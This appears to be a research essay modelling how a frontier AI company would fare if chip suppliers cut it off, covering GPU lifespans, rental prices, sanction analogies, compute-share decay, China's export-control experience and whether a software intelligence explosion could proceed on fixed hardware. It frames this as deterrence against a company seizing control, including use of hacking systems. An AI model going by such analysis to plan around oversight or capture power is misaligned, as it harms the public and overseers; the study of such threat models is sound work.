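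### Why some investors think chips last three years

Investors also argue about how long AI chips last, but their argument is about depreciation rather than how soon chips break down. Depreciation spreads the cost of a GPU over the years its buyer expects to use it. A $30,000 GPU adds $5,000 a year to expenses if the buyer expects to use it for six years, or $10,000 a year if the estimate is three years. The longer estimate makes profits look higher in the early years.

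In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the American housing market before 2008, accused the large cloud companies of exaggerating how long their equipment lasts. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that Nvidia releases much better products every two or three years, so old ones lose their value long before they stop working.

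Nvidia replied that old chips find new work. A chip that no longer suits the training of frontier models can run finished models or do scientific computing, and a customer will pay for that. In December 2025 Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) examined this reply in CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* and rejected it. He made several points:

- Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, and the buyers of older chips formed a market only a fraction of that size.
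- Each new generation pushes down the price of the previous one, much as Tesla's price cuts on new cars pushed down the price of used ones.
- Rents for the H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10, and the A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar thought this barely covered running costs.
- Data centres have limited power, and one index rated Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips about 25 times as efficient. An owner would eventually do better to remove the old chips and use the electricity for new ones.

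His claim about running costs is doubtful. An H100 and its share of the data centre use a little over a kilowatt, judging by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour, a small fraction of the $2.10 rent. Staff, buildings and network equipment cost more than that, but they would have to be very expensive to use up the rest of the rent.

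### What happened to rents in 2026

Rents then rose, though the critics had expected them to fall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals last into 2028, when many of the chips will be about five years old.

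According to the monthly prices in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a one-year H100 contract typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, when the chip was new, and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. By then the chip had lost around a fifth of its rental value in three years, despite the arrival of a much better generation. From February, H100s available without a long contract were sold out.

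SemiAnalysis also publishes a broader index that mixes contract and advertised prices. That index did not rise, going from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, probably because cloud hosts seldom change their advertised prices, even when high demand leaves them with no chips to rent. The contract prices are better evidence because customers paid them, but SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells research to the industry, so it has an interest in an active market.

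There is less evidence for the A100. At the end of 2025, five years after its launch, customers were still paying $1.35 an hour for it. The shortage was not yet severe, and that price was already well above the cost of electricity.

This doesn't settle the accounting dispute, because a glut in 2027 could push rents down again, and Burry's estimate might turn out to be right. But the episode does explain why a shortage lengthens a chip's useful life. Suppose a cloud host has no spare electricity, and its old chip earns $2.35 an hour and costs 50 cents to run, leaving $1.85. New hardware that used the same electricity would earn $7 an hour, cost 50 cents to run and cost another $3 to buy, leaving $3.50. The host should replace the old chip, even though it works perfectly and makes money. If the host can't get the new hardware, it should keep running the old chip for $1.85 an hour.

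A company that nobody will supply can't buy better chips while the cut-off lasts, so most of the reasons Kshirsagar gives for retiring an old chip don't apply to it. The company might still earn less if rivals with newer chips undercut its prices, but market rents would not matter to a leader who used the chips for something other than selling AI services. For that leader, a chip would be worth running as long as its work was worth more than the cost of electricity and upkeep.

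### Aircraft whose makers withdrew support

Iran and Russia have both kept complex American or European machines in use after the makers stopped helping. Iran had received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States by its 1979 revolution. The American technicians left and Washington stopped supplying parts, but Iran flew the F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and a few were still flying about 40 years after the revolution.

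Iran managed this by stripping some aircraft for parts, smuggling in others and making some of its own. But its fleet was limited. Estimates of how many F-14s could fly at any one time differ widely, but most are far below 79. Iran also used up much of its stock of the long-range missiles that made the aircraft special, and it had no way to buy more. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the US government had many of them shredded to keep parts from reaching Iran.

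After Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, Boeing and Airbus stopped sending parts and technical advice to Russian airlines, and foreign leasing companies asked for hundreds of aircraft back. Russia allowed its airlines to re-register the planes and keep them. The airlines took parts from grounded aircraft and bought others through intermediaries. A Reuters investigation in 2023 found that at least $1.2 billion of parts had reached them in a little over a year. Passenger numbers fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but by 2024 they were back to roughly the 2021 level.

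The airlines still had to ground many of their newest Airbus planes because they could not get the engines properly maintained. They also lost most of their routes to Europe, and the planes they had refused to return were at risk of seizure in many countries.

In some ways chips should be easier to keep running than aircraft. A GPU has no engine blades that technicians must replace after a fixed number of flights, and its failure stops a server without endangering a crew. A company with 500,000 nearly identical chips also has far more parts to salvage than Iran had with 79 fighters.

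In other ways the comparison understates the company's difficulties. A good machine shop can copy many aircraft parts, but it can't make an H100 or its memory. Iran and Russia are states with their own customs services, and they had years to build smuggling networks. An airliner from 2015 can also still carry as many passengers as it did when new, whatever other airlines fly, while an AI company with ageing chips has to compete with rivals whose computing power keeps growing.

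## How quickly does a fleet that stops growing fall behind?

Because a company's own computing power hardly changes after a cut-off, how much the cut-off hurts depends mainly on how fast its rivals grow.

### How fast the company's share shrinks

Suppose the world's fleet grows by a factor of *g* each year while the company's fleet stays the same size. If the company's compute share at the cut-off is *s*<sub>0</sub>, its share after *t* years is

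$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{g^{t}}$$

The company's share is its fixed stock of chips divided by the world total, which grows by a factor of *g* every year.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. That is close to the trend since 2022, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates at about 3.3-fold growth a year (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1).

OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million of the world's 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 10.6%. If its fleet had stopped growing then and the world's fleet had kept tripling each year, OpenAI's share would have fallen to 3.5% after one year and 1.2% after two. At 3.3-fold annual growth, its share would have fallen to 3.2% and 1.0%.

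Physical wear hardly changes how quickly a fleet falls behind. If 3% of OpenAI's chips also failed during the first year, its share would be 3.4% instead of 3.5%. At that failure rate, the company would need about 23 years to lose half its chips, but it would lose half its share in less than eight months. Epoch AI leaves wear out of its growth trend because the world's fleet grows much faster than it breaks down.

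A company's chips can do as much work as before even if its share of the world's computing power falls. With 1.7 million H100e, OpenAI could run as many copies of the same model two years after a cut-off as on the first day. A falling share matters when the company has to outdo others, such as in training a better model or in using its hacking systems against someone else's defences. Even before a cut-off, OpenAI had far less computing power than the rest of the world combined, so its position always depended on the others not acting together.

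### How soon a rival catches up

To compare the company with a single rival, suppose the company's frozen fleet is *r* times as large as the rival's at the start, and the rival's fleet grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the rival's fleet is *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times its original size, and it draws level when

$$g^{t} = r$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *t* ln *g* = ln *r*, so the catch-up time is

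$$T = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

If the company starts with twice the rival's computing power and the rival's computing power grows fourfold a year, the catch-up time *T* is half a year. If the company starts with three times as much, *T* is about nine and a half months. The table gives *T* in months for other cases.

| Rival's yearly growth | Company starts 1.5 times as large | Twice as large | Three times as large |
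|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.0 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.3 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.4 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| 4-fold | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |

Doubling a company's lead only adds a fixed number of months before a rival catches up, because a rival growing at a constant percentage rate takes as long to grow from a quarter of the company's size to half as from half to equal size.

The leads in the table are also larger than the real ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the most, at 1.74 million H100e. The next table shows how long each of the other four would have taken to reach that level by growing fourfold a year if OpenAI had stopped growing then.

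| Developer | Estimated fleet (million H100e) | OpenAI's lead | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.1 times | Under a month |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 1.5 times | 3.3 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 1.8 times | 4.8 months |
| xAI | 0.62 | 2.8 times | 9.0 months |

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, so DeepMind may already have been ahead. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their labs' computing power is growing, and xAI has rented much of its computing power to Anthropic. Still, the estimates suggest that no developer had twice the computing power of its nearest rival.

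Fourfold growth a year is a fair guess for a fast rival. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Spending can rise faster or slower than computing power, because chips become more cost-effective every year but rents rose in early 2026. If these trends have continued, Anthropic has probably narrowed OpenAI's lead since the end of 2025, and catching up would now take less time than the table shows.

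### The months that the pipeline adds

Chips already in the pipeline would delay the rival's catching up. If the company's fleet keeps growing for another three to six months, and the rival's grows at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at *r* during that lag. The catch-up time is then *L* + ln *r* / ln *g*, where *L* is the lag. With a twofold lead and fourfold annual growth, the company would stay ahead for nine to twelve months. OpenAI would have kept its lead over Anthropic for six to nine months.

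A company that had been growing faster than its rival would gain even more. Suppose its fleet doubles in the six months before the pipeline runs dry, a rate of fourfold a year, while the rival starts with half as much computing power and grows threefold a year. To catch up, the rival has to reach four times its starting size, which takes about 15 months from the start.

The pipeline also keeps the company's share higher. With a six-month lag, OpenAI's fleet would have reached 3.4 million H100e before it stopped growing. After a year, the company would have had 7.1% of a world total of 48 million, twice the 3.5% it would have had with no pipeline. Suppliers could remove much of this lag by stopping machines that server makers had not yet shipped.

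### If the world's supply grows more slowly

The world's chip supply is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, growth in the total stock gradually settles at the same rate. This seems to be happening already, since the stock tripled in 2025 but grew only 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

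Growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has fallen since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. Buyers may have been between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about how AI might develop, projected 2.25-fold growth a year and a world total of 100 million H100e in December 2027.

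The table applies these rates to OpenAI's 10.6% share. It also includes an extreme case in which annual chip deliveries stay at their 2025 level of about 10.7 million H100e.

| World growth | Share after one year | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year (top of Epoch AI's range) | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 3-fold | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2.6-fold | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 2.25-fold | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Deliveries stay at their 2025 level | 6.4% | 4.6% |

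Even if deliveries stayed flat, the company would lose more than half its share in two years. A frozen fleet would keep its share only if the rest of the world almost entirely stopped adding chips.

Limited funding or political opposition could slow the buildout. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. All of them except Microsoft now spend more cash than their businesses generate and need outside investors. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election where many candidates campaigned against data centres.

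Growth in 2027 could be slower even if the analysts are right. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the same five companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026. Spending $1.2 trillion in 2027 would be a 57% increase. With chips 30% more cost-effective, and if chips took the same share of spending, the companies would add roughly twice as much computing power as in 2026.

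Electricity is another possible limit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled, so computing power per watt rose about 25% a year. If a rival's electricity supply could grow by only 50% a year, its computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year, and it would need 13 months instead of six to overcome a twofold lead. With no extra electricity, the rival could still replace old chips with more efficient ones and would catch up in a little over three years.

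There is little sign of such a limit yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### If rivals get the refused chips

OpenAI's fleet was growing fourfold a year, so a cut-off at the end of 2025 would have denied it about 5.1 million H100e over the next year. If other buyers took all of those chips, as they probably would during a shortage, the world total would still reach 48 million and OpenAI's share would fall to 3.5%, as before. If the chips were never made, the world total would be about 43 million and OpenAI's share would be 4.0%.

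The refused chips would help close rivals catch up only slightly sooner. If Anthropic received a quarter of them on top of its own fourfold growth, its computing power would grow about fivefold in the year, and it would match OpenAI in 2.8 months instead of 3.3. The extra chips would matter more afterwards, because Anthropic would end the year with about 6.0 million H100e instead of 4.8 million.

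Google is hard to hold back because it has its own TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped TPUs with the computing power of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That quarter's shipments had more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. DeepMind will not get all of these TPUs, because some will go to Google's cloud customers, including Anthropic.

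### Why peak speed understates the gap

The H100e doesn't count memory or the connections between chips, and newer chips have improved in both. These improvements matter a great deal for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and have to keep a lot of text in memory.

Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total peak speed of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the work, capacity to run agents is an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model already has about 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) stored and has to process about 1,000 new ones for each request. By this measure, one GB300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation is worth eight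 H200s from the generation before, compared with about two and a half by peak speed.

A company with 10.6% of this capacity at the cut-off would have 2.3% after a year in which the total grew 4.6-fold. OpenAI would have started from a better position than many, because Blackwell chips made up most of its computing power by the end of 2025. A fleet of H100s and H200s would fall behind much faster than the H100e figures suggest.

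The 4.6-fold figure probably overstates future gains. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, throughput was only about half the estimate. The step from H200 to GB300 was also unusually large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

### Chinese developers under US controls

No supplier has cut off a frontier company, so the calculations above have not been tested directly. The closest case is the Chinese AI industry, which has had restricted access to Nvidia's best chips since 2022.

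Chinese developers kept the chips they already had and at first could buy slightly weaker ones. To comply with the US rules, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s from late 2022 to the end of 2023, together equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. H800 sales rose from about 7,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, just before the US banned the chip that October. Part of the increase was ordinary growth in production, since H100 sales also rose more than fourfold over the same months, but buyers may also have been stockpiling.

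It takes nearly seven of the next permitted chip, the H20, to match the peak speed of one H100. Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, but by that measure they amounted to only 144,000 H100e.

In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, and Beijing became the main obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government is withholding approval for large imports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

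Chinese companies have filled part of the gap by renting chips abroad. Tencent has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, and Moonshot has been discussing clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe. The White House has accused Moonshot of using restricted chips through a facility in Thailand, and China's embassy calls the accusations unfounded. Most such rentals were legal for years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, a bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House of Representatives but has been stalled in the Senate for more than ten months, and the Commerce Department did not restrict large rentals until November.

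Smuggling has added more chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s at about $25,000 each, or fewer if it also had to cover the rest of the servers.

Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that these chips' combined computing power is about 4% of what Nvidia produces. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

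*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1 kilowatts. China has plenty of electricity, so it can waste some, but it has too few good chips to power.

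Domestic chips are also harder to program. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Some developers say they have trained large models without Western chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible.

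### How much computing power they have in total

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese users have access to a total of 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The institute expects 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million in foreign clouds. US-designed chips would still provide about 65% of the 2027 total.

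These numbers are larger than estimates of what Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented ones as belonging to the cloud provider.

The Chinese fleet is growing about 1.9-fold a year on the institute's forecast. If a restricted buyer's fleet grows by a factor of *h* each year and the world's by *g*, the buyer's share is multiplied by *h*/*g* each year. Suppose chips sold worldwide grow 2.6-fold in 2026, from Epoch AI's 20 million H100e to about 52 million, and 2.6-fold again in 2027. Chinese users would then have about 9% at the end of 2026 and 6.5% a year later. A frozen fleet that started at 9% would fall to about 3.4% over the same year. The two organisations may count chips differently, so the comparison is only approximate, but it shows how much more slowly a buyer's share falls under a partial cut-off than under a complete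 one.

### How far their models trail

Chinese models have stayed behind American ones, usually by several months. A January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. Other measures give somewhat different answers:

- Many of the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, are Chinese. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025.
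- On cyber tasks the gap was larger. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model and performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.
- A joint US and UK assessment found that Kimi K3 was well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities, according to Heffernan.
- In March 2026, people comparing answers on the website Arena rated the top American model only about 2.7% above the top Chinese one. Arena measures which answers people like, so it is a poor guide to the abilities that a seizure of control would need.

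These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test. American companies may keep stronger models private for a while, in which case the real gap is larger.

China trails the US by much less time in models than in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that US models are only about 6.5 months ahead. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of its rivals' computing power would need two years to reach the level they have today.

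Much of the difference may come from distillation, or training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The institute calculated that a 16-fold advantage would give the US a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not distil American models, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. China has rejected American accusations that its companies distil American models on a large scale. But even 13 months is well short of two years, so computing power is not the only thing that determines how good a model is.

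### What the Chinese case can and cannot tell us

After four years of restricted chip supply, no Chinese developer is clearly in front. This supports one part of the deterrence argument, that a company that lost its chip supply could expect its rivals to overtake it. But Chinese developers have stayed only months behind. If a company whose fleet stopped growing started level with a rival that grew fourfold a year, it would have a sixteenth of the rival's computing power after two years. If the Chinese pattern held, its models might then be only half a year to a year behind.

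That estimate deserves little weight, because the Chinese developers were never completely cut off. They bought permitted chips, rented better ones abroad and had a domestic industry, and their combined computing power nearly doubles each year. A company that suppliers refused entirely would add no computing power once its outstanding orders had been delivered. It would also be on its own, whereas Chinese developers can learn from each other and have a government that wants them to succeed.

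They have also been following others, so they could read published research and study or copy existing models, which is easier than discovering a method first. A company cut off while in the lead would have nobody to copy until its rivals had passed it. It could then use published work and open-weight models as freely as anyone, but rivals that knew what its leader had done would probably try to keep it away from their best closed models.

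In other respects the Chinese developers had the harder task. A frontier company would start with some of the best chips and software that its engineers know well, whereas Chinese developers have had to use H20s and poorly documented domestic accelerators. They also started with much smaller fleets than OpenAI or Google has now. OpenAI would start with 1.7 million H100e, about 11 times the computing power of all the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before the US banned them.

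## How much can a frontier company achieve on a fixed fleet?

A company that cannot add chips can still get more out of the ones it has, because engineers keep finding ways to train and run a model of a given quality with less computation. Epoch AI expects that if chip purchases levelled off across the industry, companies could still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

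Researchers measure these gains as software efficiency. If a new method reaches the same quality with a third of the computation, software efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines this with the chips themselves:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{hardware} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

A company with 1 million H100e whose software efficiency triples can train a model that would previously have taken 3 million H100e.

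### How fast software improves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates of how fast software efficiency improves. The best known, from 2024, is that it triples each year in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two later estimates also cover the training that follows pretraining, and give 3.5-fold (2025) and tenfold (2026) a year. A simple check gives a similar rate of about 2.5-fold a year, based on the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text, which fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

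These numbers are less certain than they look because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Analysts usually attribute to software whatever improvement the growth in training computation doesn't explain, so an error in the computation estimate becomes an error in the software estimate. Companies have also published little about their training runs since 2024. The examples below use the threefold figure.

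### A frozen fleet against a growing one

Suppose two companies start with equal compute and use the same software, which improves threefold a year. One has lost its chip supply, and the other's fleet grows fourfold a year. After one year, the company with the fixed fleet has three times its original effective compute, and its rival has 12 times. After two years, they have nine times and 144 times.

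The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, gives a rough estimate of how much each company's models would improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past models that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. If software counts the same as hardware and both companies scale up their training runs in proportion, the frozen company gains 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points in a year, and the rival gains about 16. For comparison, the much later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The frozen company would still improve a great deal, but at a little under half the rival's pace.

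A private software lead would narrow the gap. With software efficiency tripling every year, a company whose secret methods were six months ahead would be about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival, enough to offset just under five months of the rival's fourfold annual chip growth. Offsetting a full year of that growth would take a lead of about 15 months. To stay level, the company would have to extend its lead by 15 months every year, so its software would have to improve 2.3 times as fast as the rival's. If software normally improved tenfold a year, 1.6 times as fast would be enough, because hardware would then account for a smaller share of everyone's progress.

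The threefold annual gain in software efficiency probably overstates what a company with a fixed fleet could achieve, though. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at AI companies has also grown about threefold a year, since both staff and the computing power for experiments have been growing at roughly that rate. In the simplest model that fits both trends, a constant research effort adds a constant amount of efficiency each year, about 1.1 times the starting level. If a company's research effort stopped growing when its fleet did, it would have 2.1 times its original efficiency after one year and 3.2 times after two, instead of 3 and 9.

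To do better, it would have to increase its research effort without buying chips, and AI systems that do research are the obvious way.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

AI systems that improve their own software could set off a software intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes the systems more capable and lets them run on less compute, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers, which improve the software again. If each round comes faster than the last, progress accelerates without new hardware.

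Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets a demanding threshold for such an explosion, a rise in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. It puts the chance of this at 10% to 40% and presents the whole argument as a rough research note. A rise of that size would equal more than eight years of a rival's chips growing fourfold a year, so hardware would hardly matter to the company that achieved it first.

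A cut-off would make this loop more important to a company. Normally a better model also earns more money, which the company can spend on chips to train an even better one. Without suppliers, the company loses that second loop and has to rely on software and data.

The software loop can sustain itself if its gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that raising a model's score on the capabilities index by one point takes about 15% more effective compute, and that making software 15% better takes about 15% more research effort. So if each additional point makes research more than 15% more productive, the next point comes sooner than the last and the loop sustains itself. If each point adds less than 15%, the loop still helps but fades unless other inputs grow.

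### The reply that experiments need chips

Critics answer that researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and that this takes chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much a company can achieve on a fixed fleet depends on how well additional thinking can replace missing computation. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other without limit. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. At σ = 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

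Forethought's note uses a standard formula from economics for this. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, a company has *L* times as much research labour as before, and the two inputs have equal weight, the speed of software progress compared with today is

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

If σ is 0.71, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about four times as fast. In that case ρ is −0.4, 100<sup>−0.4</sup> is 0.158, its average with 1 is 0.579, and raising that average to the power −2.5 gives 3.9.

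| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

The value 0.71 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Writers at Epoch AI used it as an example when they argued that an explosion might soon fizzle out. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The values of about 0 and 2.58 come from the only attempt in this debate to estimate the parameter from AI companies' behaviour.

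Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers' pay rose over this period while computation became much cheaper. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more computation per researcher, computation and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu initially found that they were, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.6.

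They then allowed for the possibility that, as models grow, experiments may have to grow too to be informative about the largest ones. They counted how many experiments near the size of its largest training runs a company could afford, and these became more expensive relative to researchers. With this change, the same 27 yearly observations gave a σ of about −0.1. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

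So the best available data supports both sides, depending on which model one believes. The data is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI's estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, because the regression would absorb it. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

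### What each value would mean for a company without suppliers

In the simple model above, a cut-off company that keeps its research effort at *Y* times its old level has 1 + 1.1*Y* times its starting efficiency after a year. To match the rival's twelvefold gain, it needs a *Y* of about 10.

The company could never reach the required *Y* at σ = 0.71, because even unlimited labour would give it only about a sevenfold gain. It would need roughly 1,000 times its original research labour at σ = 0.83, about 100 times at σ = 1, and only about 25 times at σ = 2.58. Over two years, the rival would have gained 144-fold, so *Y* would have to be about 65, which no amount of labour could achieve at σ = 0.83.

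This estimate could be too low because it keeps labour constant, while better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers as the year went on. It could also be too high because *Y* grows in proportion to the number of researchers, and large groups usually chase some of the same ideas.

### Can better software replace the missing experiments?

Forethought has several answers to the bottleneck argument. In studies of other industries, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by about a factor of two. A software explosion would change it by many factors of ten, so the manufacturing numbers may be a poor guide. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

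If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Both inputs to research then grow together, and the number of experiments can rise even though the fleet stays the same size.

Someone who accepts Whitfill and Wu's second result can argue that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software doesn't increase their number. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is a decent argument against a σ near 0, but a weaker one against 0.7 or 0.8, because companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers could have made up for the drop in experiments.

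Some software improvements may also help only large training runs, which would be a particular problem for a company with a fixed fleet. A study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They consider an extreme case in which software beyond a certain level is useless without matching hardware. Suppose capability is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is software efficiency and *T* is training compute. A company with *T* = 1 and *A* = 1 that triples its software efficiency still has a capability of 1, while a rival with the same improved software and *T* = 4 has a capability of 12.

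Nobody thinks the world is quite like that. Companies may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs grew every year. A company stuck with its present fleet would look for other methods, as academic groups with few chips already do. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would also still be a large fleet. But a company with a fixed fleet couldn't count on matching the historical rate of progress, because it would need methods that the leading companies have had little reason to look for.

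Researchers disagree about the bottleneck partly because they have so little evidence. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* finds that its most important unknown cannot yet be measured and has no historical analogue. An AI company could learn a good deal by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips and comparing the results. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

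### What AI adds to research in 2026

AI already speeds up some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues gather the main figures from the first seven months of 2026:

- In a survey by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI.
- Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain when the company tested Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate.
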